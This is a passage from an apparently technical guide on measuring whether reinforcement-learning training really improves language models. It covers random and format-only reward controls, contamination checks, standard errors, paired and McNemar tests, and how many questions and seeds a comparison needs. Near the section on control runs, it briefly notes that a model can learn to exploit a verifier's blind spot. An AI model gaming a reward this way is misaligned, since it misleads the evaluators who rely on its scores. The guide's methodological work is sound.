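Across all 14 cases, the reported score was higher in eight and lower in six, with an average difference of about 2 points. On AIME 2024, for which all seven models have scores, the reported score was higher six times and by about 5 points on average. Selective reporting would produce that pattern on the field's favourite test, but so could differences in temperature and prompt, and we can't separate these explanations using this comparison. It also covers only the trained models' scores, so it measures the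 effect of the choice of settings, not how much each model gained from training.

The paper recommends that any claim of a gain include a plot of accuracy against the number of attempts for both the baseline and trained models, up to the same maximum. If the trained model's curve is higher throughout, the claim doesn't depend on the number of attempts chosen. If the curves cross, the team has to say how many attempts its users will make.

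### A gain that became a loss

Even when the same script evaluates both models, a setting they share can affect whether training appears to have helped. Verma trained Qwen3-14B and tested it on AIME 2024 with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 26.7%. Verma recorded this as a success, then repeated the comparison with thinking mode on, which let both models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

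| Setting | Starting model | Trained model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 10.0% | 26.7% | +16.7 |
| Thinking mode on (average of four seeds) | 45.8% | 22.2% | −23.6 |

Changing the setting had little effect on the trained model's score but more than quadrupled the starting model's. Verma concludes that the greedy result came mostly from how the models presented a single short answer, and that training had damaged the longer reasoning. On a 30-question test, the greedy gain is only five more correct answers. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the loss is averaged over several seeds and Verma found it large compared with the noise.

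Both rows are correct measurements, so evaluators have to specify the mode in the decision rule in advance. The sensible choice is the mode people will use. Here that was thinking mode, and the run failed in that mode.

### What random, format-only and correct rewards isolate

Even if the trained model scores higher than the baseline under the same test conditions, the reward may not be the cause. The update procedure, the training prompts and practice with the answer format could each raise the score. Control runs isolate the reward's effect by changing the reward and keeping the rest of the training setup the same.

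Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under each of five different rewards, all of which were either 0 or 1. The five runs used the same questions, except that the run with incorrect rewards used only those for which the starting model's most common answer was wrong.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its final answer is right | 29.1 |
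| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format only | it puts anything at all in the answer box | 13.8 |

The random reward contains no information about the answers, so any gain under it must come from the update procedure, the prompts or chance. The format-only reward adds only the information that answers belong in a box. The correct reward adds information about which answers are right, so its lead over the other two is the best evidence that correctness feedback contributed to the gain.

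The format-only reward produced a smaller gain than the random reward despite carrying more information, so the effects of the rewards don't simply add up. The runs also changed the model in different ways. The 7.7-point difference between the gains from correct and random rewards therefore can't be treated as the effect of correctness.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, versus 28.0% for plain-language answers. Under the random reward, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6%. Under the correct reward, that share rose at first and then fell, while the plain-language answers became more accurate. To check that the switch to code mattered, Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, the model used code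 in more than 99% of its answers, and its accuracy also rose.

The random reward therefore made an existing habit more common. Models without such a useful habit mostly did not benefit. Scores for Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models generally stayed flat or fell under the random and incorrect rewards. The correct reward also had a clearer lead on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

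### Why a random reward can raise a score

When a coin flip decides the reward, good and bad answers are equally likely to be rewarded, so the expected advantage of every answer is zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out that the training curve should therefore be flat when averaged over many seeds. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the curves stayed flat for RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the expected reward more closely than GRPO does. GRPO raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another.

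One explanation is clipping, which in GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Common habits therefore have more room to grow than rare ones. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, the steady rise disappeared, and repeated runs went up or down by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derived an upper bound on the effect and concluded that it is too small to guide learning. In their analysis, clipping makes the model more certain of its answers, which doesn't by itself make them better.

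Another candidate is contamination, which means that the test questions were in the text the model first learned from. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* checks for this by showing a model the first 80% of each problem and seeing whether it gives the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 58.0% of MATH-500 but for none of the newer AIME 2025. A small Llama model scored 2.8% on MATH-500 and zero on AIME 2025. The check can miss contamination if the model saw only paraphrased questions, so a low score does not prove that the test is clean.

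In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization in a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained on such rewards. During training, the model assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of the problems, as expected if it were recalling answers rather than working them out. The team traced the recall to particular middle layers, and could raise or lower the score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons there. The gain was small on LiveMathBench, which they treat as uncontaminated. The model improved on the same questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned to present its answers better.

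The remaining explanation is that the starting model was already strong. If rewards are assigned by coin flip and 14 of 16 answers are right, about one wrong answer is rewarded. If only 4 are right, about six wrong answers are. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards so do less damage to a strong model and make a gain more likely. They also report gains in Llama models, which contamination of the Qwen family can't explain. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several surprising claims of this kind, including training on a single example, and found that many held only where the model already had a high pass@k on the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards also worked on harder tasks.

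### Sixteen runs on the same coin flips

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran an experiment whose results none of the three explanations fully accounts for. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, one from the end of its main pre-training and a later one trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. They generated one set of answers from each checkpoint, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on both sets. The answers stayed fixed, so both checkpoints learned from the same material within each set. Each pairing of checkpoint and answer set had 16 runs of 500 updates, and the test used synthetic arithmetic problems.

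| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting score | Best final score | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both learners, so it can't explain the difference. Memorized test questions are also an unlikely cause, because the problems were synthetic. Mao and colleagues conclude that some random updates brought out an ability the later checkpoint already had but was not yet using.

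The run that went from 13.5% to 80.0% gained 66.5 points. That one run accounts for about 4.2 points of the 4.5-point mean across 16 runs, and the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. A team that trained once would most likely have seen little change, but it could have seen the 66.5-point gain. In the last row of the table, the gain was spread across more runs, and the average is still almost 12 points without the best run.

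In a separate experiment with 32 seeds per condition, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens and again assigned rewards at random. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real test problems. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no run ever scored above 23%. The model had no problems to practise on in either condition, so the instruction must have been enough to make it answer in a way that random updates could strengthen.

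### What a control run can and cannot prove

A score gain under random rewards is real. The model that reached 80% correctly answers four out of five held-out problems and could be useful for arithmetic. But the reward was unrelated to the right answers, so it can't have taught the model which answers were right.

Choosing the best of 16 runs trained on coin-flip rewards brings information about the correct answers back in, because someone has to score all 16 against those answers to know that one reached 80%. That run's success is evidence about the starting model and the search across runs, not about the reward.

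A control therefore needs as many seeds as the main recipe. One run with correct rewards and one with random rewards can't establish a difference of 7.7 points when random-reward runs of the same model can end more than 60 points apart. The control should also use the same prompts, number of updates and rule for choosing a checkpoint.

A control run with coin-flip rewards may also receive more updates than the run it is meant to match. A group of answers produces an update only if its rewards differ. In a group of 16, coin flips almost never come out all the same, but real rewards often do, because the model gets all 16 answers to an easy question right and all 16 to a very hard one wrong. Shuffling the real rewards among the answers within each group avoids this problem, because it keeps the number of rewarded answers in each group and removes only the connection between rewards and right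 answers.

How much a control proves depends on its result:

- If the random-reward runs gain about as much as the correct-reward runs, the team has no evidence that correctness feedback mattered. It may still have a better model.
- If the random-reward runs stay flat and the correct-reward runs rise, the content of the reward mattered. The format-only control can then show whether the model learned more than where to put its answer.
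- If the correct reward wins on an old test but not on a new one, memorization is a likely reason.

Beating a control run trained on random rewards doesn't rule out reward hacking. A model can learn to exploit a verifier's blind spot only if the exploit is rewarded consistently, and random rewards don't do that. A model that learned the exploit could therefore beat the control by a wide margin on any test with the same blind spot.

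Adding two control rewards, each with a full set of seeds, triples the compute needed for training. Shorter control runs may be enough to give a warning. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, most rewards produced large gains in the first 50 steps, though random rewards took more than 100 steps to help the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model. Controls are most useful when the starting model already has a high pass@k on the task, because misleading rewards seem to work best on such models. A team needs controls to claim that a new reward taught the model something, but it can skip them if it only wants to know whether recipe B beats recipe A, since A's runs already serve as the comparison.

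Shao and colleagues also recommend testing a new reward on more than one model family. They repeated two published methods on ten models and found strong gains for Qwen models but, with few exceptions, none for the others.

### Training on the test questions as a control

Another kind of control asks how much a model would gain by cheating. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions, then gave both the test. They define the Oracle Performance Gap as

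gap = (score after training on the test questions − score after training on the training questions) / score after training on the test questions

A large gap means that seeing the test questions in advance helps a lot. With reinforcement learning it barely helped. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over ten evaluations:

| Benchmark | Starting model | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | Gap |
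|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% | 0.16% |
| HeadQA | 52.24% | 75.20% | 75.60% | 0.53% |

The amount of training data made little difference on MATH either, where a tenth of the training questions was enough to reach 73.64%. With supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, a model trained on worked solutions to the training questions scored 42.00%, about 35% lower than the 64.20% scored by a model trained on the test questions. Both scores are below the starting model's 68.80%, so supervised fine-tuning made the model worse in both cases and is a poor baseline.

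Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a separate test set is no longer enough to show that a model trained with reinforcement learning has learned something general. A model that had learned the general skill perfectly would do as well on unseen questions as on familiar ones, so the gap between its scores would be near zero. The gap could also be near zero for a model that had only picked up a format or a habit, because it could learn that equally well from either set of questions.

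Comparing scores at each difficulty level can reveal differences that an average hides. The same researchers trained five models, each on MATH problems of a single difficulty level, and tested them on all five levels. The average scores were nearly identical, but models trained on easy problems did badly on hard ones, while models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones. Reporting the score at each level requires no extra testing, since the answers already exist, but each level has fewer questions, so its score is noisier.

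## How many questions and repeated answers a test needs

Testing both models with the same script removes errors that favour one of them, but each score is still noisy. Even a fixed checkpoint's score depends on which questions are on the test and which answers the model samples. A team can use a short calculation to find the size of this noise and how many questions it needs.

### The standard error of a score

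Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger collection of possible questions. The quantity of interest is p, the model's accuracy over the whole collection. If the model answers each question once, its score on a question is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the score has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

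standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

On a reasonably large test, the measured accuracy is within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. The table gives this distance, called the 95% half-width, for an accuracy of 50%, where the noise is greatest.

| Questions | Standard error (points) | 95% half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | ±17.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |

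Halving the error takes four times as many questions. If two models each take a different 500-question test, the confidence interval for the difference between their scores has a half-width of about 6 points, which is √2 times the half-width for a single score.

Verma ran into this problem with a search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that looks up information before answering. Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, slightly ahead of published results for agents with 7 billion parameters (65.6% and 41.2%). With 500 questions per dataset, its scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%, below the published results. Some neighbouring checkpoints also swapped ranks, but the version of the training recipe that had looked best remained the best.

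The 11-point drop on TriviaQA is about 1.4 standard errors of the smaller test, so chance can explain it. A drop was also likely because Verma had picked the checkpoint for its high scores. Verma now uses 36 questions only for a rough check and at least 500 to choose a checkpoint.

Even in a larger test, with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of the same agent gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Verma suspects a difference in procedure, such as how answers were extracted or how the search tool was described, but has not identified it.

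The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. A reading test may have many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong together. The remedy is to treat each passage, rather than each question, as one independent observation. Miller found that allowing for this dependence tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. Underestimated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

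### Differences between questions and randomness within them

Two models can both have an accuracy of 50% when one always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest, while the other solves every question half the time. If each model answers every question once, both scores have the same standard error. Asking the first model again gives no new information, but asking the second model many times shows that its accuracy is almost exactly 50%.

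Most models fall between these extremes. Let x be the probability that the model solves a particular question. The variance of a single answer's score then has two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of x between questions + average of x(1 − x) within questions

If the model answers each question K times and the team averages the results, the second part shrinks by a factor of K and the first stays the same:

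standard error = √((variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n)

In Miller's example, x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The variance is then 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them.

| Answers per question | Standard error, 30 questions (points) | Standard error, 500 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 | 1.3 |

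Four answers to each of 500 questions give the same precision here as one answer to each of 1,000, but the model has to generate twice as many answers. Treating those 2,000 answers as independent would understate the standard error as 1.1 points instead of 1.6. The correct method is to average the answers to each question, then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages.

If a team cares only about the exact questions in the test, the randomness within questions is the only noise. A claim that the model has become better at mathematics also has to allow for noise from the choice of questions. If a team tests a checkpoint ten times on the same questions, the spread of the ten scores doesn't include that noise.

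### Repeated tests of nine mathematics models

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 questions) and MATH-500, changing only the evaluation seed. They report that scores varied by 5 to 15 points, with the largest variation on the two small tests, AIME and AMC. They call these figures standard deviations, but the standard deviations in their main results are mostly between 2 and 9 points on small tests. Twenty scores with a standard deviation of 4 points typically span about 15 points from lowest to highest, so the larger figures make more sense as ranges.

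They also found that the average was very unstable with one run, still unstable with two, and much steadier with ten. They recommend at least ten runs on small tests.

Averaging ten runs removes only part of the noise. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting model for many of the methods tested, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Averaging ten runs cuts that to about 1.5 points. But the formula for a single run gives a total standard error of 8.3 points, and variation in the model's answers to the same question accounts for only about a third of the total variance. The rest comes from which questions are on the test, and more runs don't reduce it. The ten-run average therefore still has a standard error of about 7 points as a measure of how well the model solves competition problems in general.

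The machine matters too, since one model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models with one standard procedure, running AIME and AMC ten times and larger tests three times. The table shows the starting model and four models that other teams had trained from it with reinforcement learning. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

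| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (start) | 28.7 ± 4.8% | 22.3 ± 5.2% | 84.9 ± 0.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6% | 24.7 ± 6.5% | 84.2 ± 1.1% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5% | 24.0 ± 6.4% | 86.6 ± 1.9% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3% | 27.0 ± 3.7% | 87.9 ± 1.2% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6% | 30.3 ± 4.3% | 87.8 ± 1.0% |

They retested nine models trained from this starting point, and only DeepScaleR showed a robust, significant gain across the tests. Two of the other eight were trained mainly to give shorter answers, so a gain in accuracy was not expected. FastCuRL and II-Thought improved modestly, mostly on AIME 2024.

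Collecting more answers to the same questions can't show whether a model's lead will hold on other questions. STILL-3 led by 6 points on AIME 2024, about 2.6 times the standard error from random variation in answers to the same question, so it probably does better on those 30 problems. But its lead on AIME 2025 was only 1.7 points. Either AIME 2024 happened to suit STILL-3, or its developers had tuned their method to that test.

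Gains held up much better when training began from a base model without earlier training on worked reasoning. Oat-Zero-7B, for example, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, while its base model scored 64.3%. Three methods applied to Qwen2.5 base models produced consistently significant gains, especially on the larger tests, though these were usually no better than the gains from Qwen's own instruction tuning. The paper's summary that reinforcement learning brings only modest improvements therefore fits models that could already reason before training better than it fits models trained from a base model.

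### Sixty thousand attempts by software agents

Scores on larger tests vary less, but a gain of two or three points can still be noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues on which automated tests check each fix. Each model ran with two scaffolds (programs that let a model run commands and edit files), each at two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

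The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B with one scaffold averaged 23.9%, with runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. Someone who compared its worst run with its best would see a 5-point gain even though the agent had not changed.

Small differences grow because an agent's early choices affect everything it does later. In two attempts to fix a page-numbering tool, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then phrased its next step differently. In one attempt it then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

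The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If σ is that standard deviation and Δ is the gain to detect, the number of runs for each agent is

runs = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the comparison would detect a real gain of size Δ four times out of five.

| Gain to detect | Runs if σ = 0.7 points | Runs if σ = 1.5 points | Runs if σ = 1.8 points |
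|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Running two agents 36 times each takes 36,000 attempts. The smallest numbers in the table are too low because the formula treats σ as known, and two runs are too few to estimate it.

All these runs use the same 500 tasks, so the formula accounts only for how results vary when an agent repeats the same task. Thirty-six runs can show that one agent is a point better on these tasks, but not that it is better at fixing software in general.

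Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) did not remove the noise. The standard deviation never fell and sometimes rose, because rounding and batching in the software that runs the models still caused differences. The setting also changed what the test measured. DeepSWE-preview's average with one scaffold dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and shows that doing so can turn randomness within questions into differences between questions, which averaging repeated answers can't remove.

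*ReasonBENCH* repeatedly tested ten reasoning strategies and ten models on six benchmarks and found that results often varied enough between runs to change their ranking.

### Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions

A team can compare the starting and trained models more precisely with the same data by using a paired test, which looks at the difference between their scores on each question. The same questions are usually hard for both models, so an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference.

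Suppose both models answer the same 500 questions once. The starting model gets 250 right. The trained model correctly answers 40 questions that the starting model got wrong, but misses 25 that the starting model got right. It therefore gets 265 right, a gain of 3 percentage points. The other 435 results stay the same.

Each question has a difference of +1 if training fixed it, −1 if training broke it, and 0 otherwise. The shares of fixed and broken questions are 0.08 and 0.05, so

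variance of the difference = 0.08 + 0.05 − (0.08 − 0.05)² = 0.129

paired standard error = √(0.129 / 500) = 1.6 points

The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +6.2 points, so it just includes zero.

McNemar's test uses only the 65 questions whose result changed. If the two models were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a fix as a break. The test statistic is

(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 3.46

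which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. An unpaired test compares 50% with 53% as if the models had taken different tests. Its standard error is 3.2 points and its p-value is about 0.34. To match the precision of the paired test, it would need almost four times as many questions.

The same 3-point gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many results changed.

| Fixed | Broken | Gain (points) | Paired standard error (points) | p-value |
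|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 25 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 115 | 100 | 3 | 2.9 | 0.31 |

Nobody can calculate these p-values from the two average scores alone, so teams should publish the result for every question. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates paired errors from these results and accounts for related questions and repeated answers.

The example with 65 changes is more favourable than most. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 50% accuracy, that means about 125 changed results out of 500, and a 3-point gain would have a p-value of about 0.18.

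Many of those changes are sampling noise. Averaging repeated answers to each question reduces this noise, and helps most when the two models are closely related. Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions. An unpaired statistical test needs a difference of about 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05, a paired test needs about 8, and a paired test that also averages many answers per question needs only 2 to 4.

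Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. One run scored higher than the other throughout, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because every point on the curves came from the same 500 tasks. If those tasks happened to favour one run, they would have favoured it at every point. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish the runs. In a paired analysis, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Because that average covers several checkpoints, it is better for comparing training recipes than for choosing a checkpoint.

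When each model answers every question several times, the team should take the difference between the two models' average scores on each question, then calculate the standard error of those differences. McNemar's test works only when each model has a single right-or-wrong result per question.

### When the test is too small for these formulas

The 1.96 multiplier relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the resulting error bars are usually much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend other methods and provide a Python library for Bayesian ones.

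The formula clearly fails when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. If it gets 2 right, the interval runs from −2% to 16%, although accuracy can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a standard replacement, runs from 89% to 100% in the first case and from 2% to 21% in the second. A Bayesian interval that assumes at the start that every accuracy is equally likely is almost the same as the Wilson interval in the first case.

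Paired tests have a similar problem when few results change. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* follows the common rule of calculating the p-value from the binomial distribution, as for a series of coin flips, when fewer than 20 results change. This exact test tends to miss real differences, so Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result.

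Suppose training fixes five of 30 questions and breaks one, a gain of 13 points. The exact p-value is 0.22 and the mid-p value is 0.125, neither significant at the 5% level. Even if training breaks nothing, it must fix at least five questions, a gain of 17 points, for the mid-p value to fall below 0.05. Verma's greedy-decoding result on AIME 2024 was a net gain of five questions. Its mid-p value would be 0.03 if training fixed five and broke none, but 0.07 if it fixed six and broke one.

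The result of a very small test can also depend on a single unusual score. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks. One led by 5.4 points, mainly because of a 30-point difference on one task. After three new runs of each configuration, the lead was 0.35 points and the difference on that task was zero. The first baseline score on that task had been unusually low. With only five paired averages, Jarmak used the t-distribution, which replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.78 to allow for uncertainty in the standard error.

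### Choosing between more questions and more answers

A paired test can be sized before training. Let D be the variance between questions in the true difference between the two models, and W the variance of one answer within a question, assumed equal for both models. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, Miller's formula becomes

questions = 7.85 × (D + 2W / K) / gain²

where the gain is a fraction, so 3 points is 0.03. In the worked example with 65 changed results, D + 2W is about 0.129, which gives 1,126 questions. With only 500, a real 3-point gain would reach significance a little less than half the time.

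The next table assumes that solve rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as before, and that the correlation between the two models' solve rates is 0.5. D is then 1/12 and W is 1/6.

| Answers per question, per model | Questions to detect 3 points | Questions to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 8,200 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 3,300 |
| 16 | 910 | 2,000 |
| Unlimited | 730 | 1,600 |

Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gain takes 969 questions if there is no randomness within questions. This figure uses D = 1/9, although the same assumptions give 1/12. With either value, Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is reasonable for gains of this size.

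The sample plan for recipes A and B has 1,000 questions and four answers per question. On these assumptions, it could reliably detect a difference of about 3.6 points between one checkpoint of each recipe, but not the 2-point difference the team cares about. The plan's eight training runs per recipe provide more answers but also add variation between runs.

Comparing closely related models may take far fewer questions. If D were only 1/100, a test with 16 answers per question would need about 600 questions to detect a 2-point gain. With one answer per question, it would still need about 6,700, because random variation between answers to the same question would make up almost all the noise. A team can estimate D and W by testing two existing checkpoints several times on the same questions.

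For a fixed total number of answers, adding good questions is usually better than repeating the same ones, because each new question reduces both kinds of noise. Repeated answers are useful when questions are scarce, as with a competition that publishes 30 a year, or when writing and checking new ones costs more than running the model.

With enough answers, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, such as the one between Wang's two hypothetical models, one of which solves every question 60% of the time and the other 61%. A significant gain must therefore still reach the plan's minimum for a gain that matters.

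## How many training runs a comparison needs

Testing a checkpoint on more questions and sampling more answers gives a better estimate of how good that checkpoint is, but doesn't show how good a checkpoint from another training run with the same recipe would be. No matter how precisely a team tests one model from recipe A and one from recipe B, it learns only which model is better, not which recipe is.

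In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found that a larger test set did little to reduce the variation between training runs. They fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times, without reinforcement learning, and changed only the seed. For each resulting model, they divided the error rate for the worst-served accent group by the rate for the best-served one. Enlarging the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the confidence interval for a single model's ratio nine times narrower, but the standard deviation of the ratio across the six models fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

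The two kinds of noise add up. Let σ_train be the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs of one recipe, and σ_answers the standard deviation that comes from sampling one answer per question. If each model answers every question K times, the standard deviation of a run's measured score is

σ = √(σ_train² + σ_answers² / K)

If σ_train is 1 point and σ_answers is 2 points, then σ is 2.2 points with one answer per question and 1.1 points with sixteen. More answers per question can't bring σ below 1 point. The choice of test questions also adds noise.

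### From noise to a number of runs

Suppose the team trains each recipe n times, with a new seed each time. The mean of n scores has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between two such means has a variance of 2σ²/n and a standard error of σ√(2/n).

The team calls the difference significant if it exceeds z_α standard errors, where z_α is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate. A true gain of exactly that size would pass only half the time. To pass 80% of the time, the true gain has to be larger by another z_β = 0.84 standard errors. Setting the gain Δ equal to (z_α + z_β) × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

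n = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

This formula has the same form as the one for repeated attempts by a software agent, but σ now measures the spread between separately trained models. If σ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 2 × 25 × 7.84 / 25, or about 16 runs per recipe. Detecting a 3-point gain takes 44 runs, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 98.

Most teams cannot do that many runs. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, one run of the new method on a 9-billion-parameter model took 89 hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, running each of two recipes sixteen times would occupy the machine for about four months.

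Reducing σ often takes less compute than adding runs, because n is proportional to σ². In the example where σ_train is 1 point and σ_answers is 2 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 20 runs per recipe with one answer per question, 8 with four answers and 5 with sixteen.

### What changes when there are only a few runs

The formula treats σ as known, but in practice the team estimates it from the same few scores, which can lie close together by luck. The t distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier. The table shows the effect for two recipes with equal numbers of runs.

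| Runs per recipe | Multiplier | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time | If σ = 1 point | If σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 3.1σ | 3.1 points | 15 points |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.0σ | 2.0 points | 10 points |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.5σ | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 16 | 2.04 | 1.0σ | 1.0 point | 5.1 points |
| 44 | 1.99 | 0.6σ | 0.6 points | 3.0 points |

The sample plan for recipes A and B has eight runs of each, so it can reliably detect its target gain of 2 points only if σ is no more than about 1.3 points. With three runs per recipe and a true gain as large as σ, the comparison would detect the gain about one time in six.

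The ordinary t-test also assumes that both recipes are equally noisy. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two sets of fine-tuning examples for a vision-language model, each followed by the same reinforcement learning. Over three seeds, the models averaged 69.58% with one set, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and 67.47% with the other, with a standard deviation of 1.08 points. The ordinary test gives the 2.1-point difference a p-value of about 0.03. Welch's test, which estimates a separate standard deviation for each recipe, gives about 0.07. Three runs are too few to establish that the noise levels really differ, so a team that can't rule out a difference in noise should write Welch's test into its plan.

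### How well a few runs measure σ

To use the formula, a team needs an estimate of σ, usually from a pilot. Suppose the pilot's estimate gives 16 runs per recipe. The next table shows how far off that run count could be, using the standard 95% interval for a standard deviation.

| Pilot runs | True σ as a multiple of the estimate | Runs per recipe actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4 to 630 |
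| 6 | 0.62 to 2.5 | 6 to 96 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 8 to 53 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 9 to 34 |

A three-run pilot is therefore almost useless for planning. Ginjala and colleagues say even their six-run estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and they needed less than half as many seeds when they used more training data.

A team can use old runs to help estimate σ. Eight earlier recipes with three seeds each give about as much information as 17 runs of a single recipe, if the recipes are equally noisy. The team can also update its estimate halfway through a comparison, with little effect on the false-alarm rate, if it looks only at the spread within each recipe and not at the difference between recipes.

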